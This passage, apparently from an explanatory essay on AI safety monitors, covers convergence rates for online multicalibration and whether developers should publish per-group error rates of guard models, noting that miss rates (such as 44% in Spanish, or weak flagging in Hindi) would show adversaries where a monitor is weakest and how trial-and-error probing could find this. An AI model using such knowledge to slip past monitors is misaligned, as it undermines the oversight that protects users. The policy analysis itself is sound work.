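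More recent work is about how quickly the errors can shrink. Over T rounds, the best algorithms' total error across all score levels grows as about T^(2/3). The average error per round therefore shrinks as about 1/T^(1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as many labels. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. The algorithm in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (2026) achieves this rate and does better on easier data. Its total error grows only as about √T when outcomes are random rather than adversarial and there are no groups, but an adversary has no reason to make the data easy.

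### Publishing group error rates

Publishing a monitor's error rates by group would show users, customers and regulators which groups it works poorly for, and would pressure the developer to improve it. Without published figures, outsiders have to test the monitor themselves, which is practical for open guard models but much harder for monitors inside a commercial service.

The same figures would show adversaries where the monitor is weakest. Adversaries could also learn this by trial and error, but in the Spanish and French example they would need roughly 25 attempts in each language to tell the miss rates of 44% and 10% apart, and every attempt risks a ban. Publication would therefore probably help people with few accounts and little patience more than well-funded groups, which can afford to run the tests.

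Publishing miss rates is riskier than publishing false-positive rates, which mainly matter to people whose harmless requests the monitor flags. But a low false-positive rate for a group can reveal a weakness, because it may mean that the monitor rarely flags anything in that group, as with Qwen3Guard in Hindi.

A reasonable compromise would be for the developer to publish false-positive rates for large groups, the list of groups tested, and the number of labels for each, and to give the miss rates to a regulator or independent auditor. The public would then have to trust the auditor. The developer could publish the miss rates later, after fixing the worst weaknesses, as software companies often do with security flaws. The developer should have a deadline for publishing them, because otherwise it could keep a weakness secret indefinitely by never fixing it.
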